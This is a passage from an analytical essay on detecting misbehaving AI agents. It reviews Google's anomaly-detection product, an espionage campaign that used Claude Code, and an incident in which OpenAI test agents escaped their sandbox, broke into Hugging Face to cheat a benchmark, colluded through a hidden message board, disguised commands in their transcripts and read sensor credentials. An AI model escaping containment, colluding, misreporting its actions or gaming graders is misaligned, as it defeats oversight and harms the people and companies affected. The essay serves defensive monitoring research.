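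The gate also uses quite a lot of tokens as a first stage. At 14,600 tokens a run, a million sessions a day would use 14.6 billion tokens, although a service with mostly harmless sessions might trigger fewer audits. Using statistics to select 1% of sessions and auditing every action in them would use about 480 million tokens a day. But if the statistics cover whole sessions, the audit starts only after the agent has finished, while the gate can stop a harmful action before it happens.

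### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google sells cloud services to companies that run their own agents, and its Agent Anomaly Detection product follows the session-level design. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to look for outliers in all traffic, the second analyses the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation, and the third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September that the product was in private preview and that the second layer uses a language model.

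Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that looks up a shop's stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. A count of repeated calls can flag this session, but it does not show whether the user is copying the catalogue for a competitor or checking the stock for an audit.

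Despite its name, the product relies heavily on content. It evaluates agents' reasoning and works only if the customer records the text of prompts and responses. It therefore cannot help an operator who does not log that text, which is one of the situations where behavioural statistics should be most useful.

The analysis also runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down, so it reports harm instead of preventing it. Account A-207, in the event record near the start, finished its task in 98 seconds, so the finding would probably arrive after the customer data was gone. Google Cloud's overview omits error rates and the share of sessions that the first layer passes on, so customers cannot tell how much harm that layer misses.

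### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate alone. The operators also told Claude they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. These tactics kept the campaign going for a while, until what Anthropic calls the "sustained nature of the attack" led to its detection.

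That phrase could describe either a behavioural detector that adds up activity over time, like a CUSUM, or a content classifier that had accumulated enough mildly suspicious requests. Anthropic does not name the detector or say how long the campaign had been running. But it responded by improving its classifiers for cyberattacks, so it evidently saw better content checks as part of the solution.

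Behavioural statistics clearly helped with a different question, how much of the work the AI had done by itself. The peak rate of several requests a second was too fast for a human operator. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote as text, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. From such patterns, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

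The ratio of data read to text produced was one of the quantities in "Detecting unusual rates and volumes" that were supported only by analogy. One real case now supports it, but as evidence of autonomy rather than misbehaviour. An authorised security test run by agents might well have the same ratio, and the attackers claimed to be running such a test.

Anthropic investigated for ten days after the first detection. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have stayed active for days after that detection, while investigators worked out which ones belonged to the campaign.

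### How Hugging Face noticed the intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to cheat on the benchmark.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. The company uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records, and a correlation between several such signals revealed the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The disclosure does not identify the signals.

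The alarm was slow to reach anyone who could act on it. *The Hugging Face Incident* (Waizel, 2026) reports that the system combined several ambiguous signals into a coherent one but did not rate it critical enough to call out staff quickly. *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* (Evron) reports the same problem, based on a briefing the team gave to other security managers. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half days, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

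OpenAI later calculated that its agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. A detector that waited for a daily total would have been too slow.

The low rating is understandable because most of the events were weak evidence on their own. Rob Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem, explains on the website of the training company SANS that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's account, in which thousands of failed attempts hid the few that worked.

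Those failures could themselves have been a signal. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the security company Kaspersky, points out that Hugging Face's defences repeatedly blocked one kind of forbidden request over several days and nobody reacted. It recommends raising the priority of blocked events when their number surges. A CUSUM on blocked requests would detect such a surge without reading any text. But Evron also notes that legitimate agents on the platform resemble attackers, so the same rule might flag many customers whose agents keep retrying a failed command.

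### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

On 27 July, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a detailed timeline. The company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the daily counts:

| 9 July | 10 July | 11 July | 12 July | 13 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,779 | 1,135 | 7,677 | 3,892 | 1,130 |

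Hugging Face could not have caught the jump on 11 July with a simple limit on these totals, because it could not have computed them at the time. The reconstruction relied on logs from an outside computer that the agents had used as their base, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face obtained those logs only while it was stopping the attack, and then matched them with its own.

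The investigation also shows why reading content can fail. The agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding. A content check would have found mostly meaningless characters in that traffic, but the times, sizes and destinations were still readable.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem in their experiment. An operator who plans to use a language model as the second stage should check beforehand that it will process harmful sessions.

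### Signals that OpenAI had earlier

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes several warnings the company had before the intrusion. Most involved Artifactory, a server from which the agents could install software packages. Some agents had discovered that they could also use it to leave messages for one another.

| Date | Signal | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | None reported |
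| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep in the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and an alert followed | OpenAI rebuilt the server and revoked credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related API calls | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |

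At least two of these signals were behavioural. A port sweep is the kind of activity Jung and colleagues built their test to detect. The July outage was a volume signal, though it came from a server failing rather than from a threshold someone had set.

Detection worked on 27 June. The alert came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the responders who investigated it correctly identified both the evaluation and the message board. They still let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why, but port sweeps are unsurprising in a test of hacking skills, and the staff may have seen this one as part of the exercise. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board even after the outage in July.

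The report records no alert at OpenAI while its agents were inside Hugging Face. The 19 July alert came six days after that attack ended and concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Hugging Face's findings thus helped OpenAI label its agents' activity there as an attack, which OpenAI's own monitoring had not done.

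In the hours between the last alert and the shutdown, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials, but an agent that can log in to the sensors might be able to change what they record.

### How the agents worked together

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the message board with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

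The agents averaged about 58 posts each over several days, which would look unremarkable in any one agent's record. Together, they posted more than 500 times an hour. The total would have looked suspicious much sooner than any individual count, because within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over 1,000 messages between them.

Linking these agents should have been easier than linking customer accounts. The agents had separate tasks, so they had no legitimate reason to communicate. They wrote their messages as folder names on the package server, so an operator could have counted new folders per hour, or checked whether agents with unrelated tasks kept looking at folders that others had just created. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active, so a graph of who wrote to whom would probably have had an obvious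 centre.

Behavioural statistics could have revealed the coordination, but a content check could have found the board too. The folder names contained readable requests for help, and many messages openly discussed cheating. The agents' written reasoning was often just as explicit.

METR also found that agents had learned to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each refers to. Either way, the attempts support the earlier argument for recording system calls and network traffic.

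METR's counts and categories are approximate. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and their data left out a small part of the activity.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has started monitoring traffic volumes and has added decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Lee also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials that no honest user has reason to try. Decoy alarms are probably much more precise than alarms from volume limits, although a curious but harmless agent might occasionally trigger a decoy.

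Most of the new monitoring is based on content. OpenAI is extending its language-model monitors of agents' reasoning and actions to training and evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, since these agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and gives no false-positive rate. Anthropic's monitors of written reasoning missed the most serious of the company's own incidents (see "False alarms when misbehaviour is rare").

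The change in procedure may matter more. OpenAI's responders should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. In June, the run continued even though responders knew what the agents were doing. Under the new rule, each false alarm that takes longer than half an hour to explain interrupts an experiment, so the rule will work only if severe alarms are fairly rare. OpenAI does not say how many it expects.

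### Cases that nobody reports

Incident reports cannot provide a detection rate, because they cover only the cases that somebody noticed. Suppose agents seriously misbehave 100 times, and ten of those cases involve large volumes or rapid activity. If operators notice only those ten, every published report will describe a striking behavioural signal, even though behaviour revealed only 10% of the cases.

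The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were also unusually easy to notice because they made thousands of failed attempts. OpenAI found that some had tried to deceive the software that graded their tasks, but found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. A malicious user who studies the alarm thresholds would probably leave much less evidence.

A suitable statistic is also easy to find once the outcome is known. Kaspersky calls the use of an internal machine's credentials from an outside address a reliable, low-noise signal, and in this intrusion it would have been. But neither Kaspersky nor Hugging Face reports how often this happens in harmless work, such as when an engineer tests something from a laptop.

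None of the companies reports how many false alarms the same signals had produced. OpenAI could publish the number of port-sweep alerts in its research network during the six months before 27 June, with the cause of each. Letting the evaluation continue was a serious mistake if there had been two such alerts, but most responders would probably have done the same after 200 alerts that all came from harmless tests.
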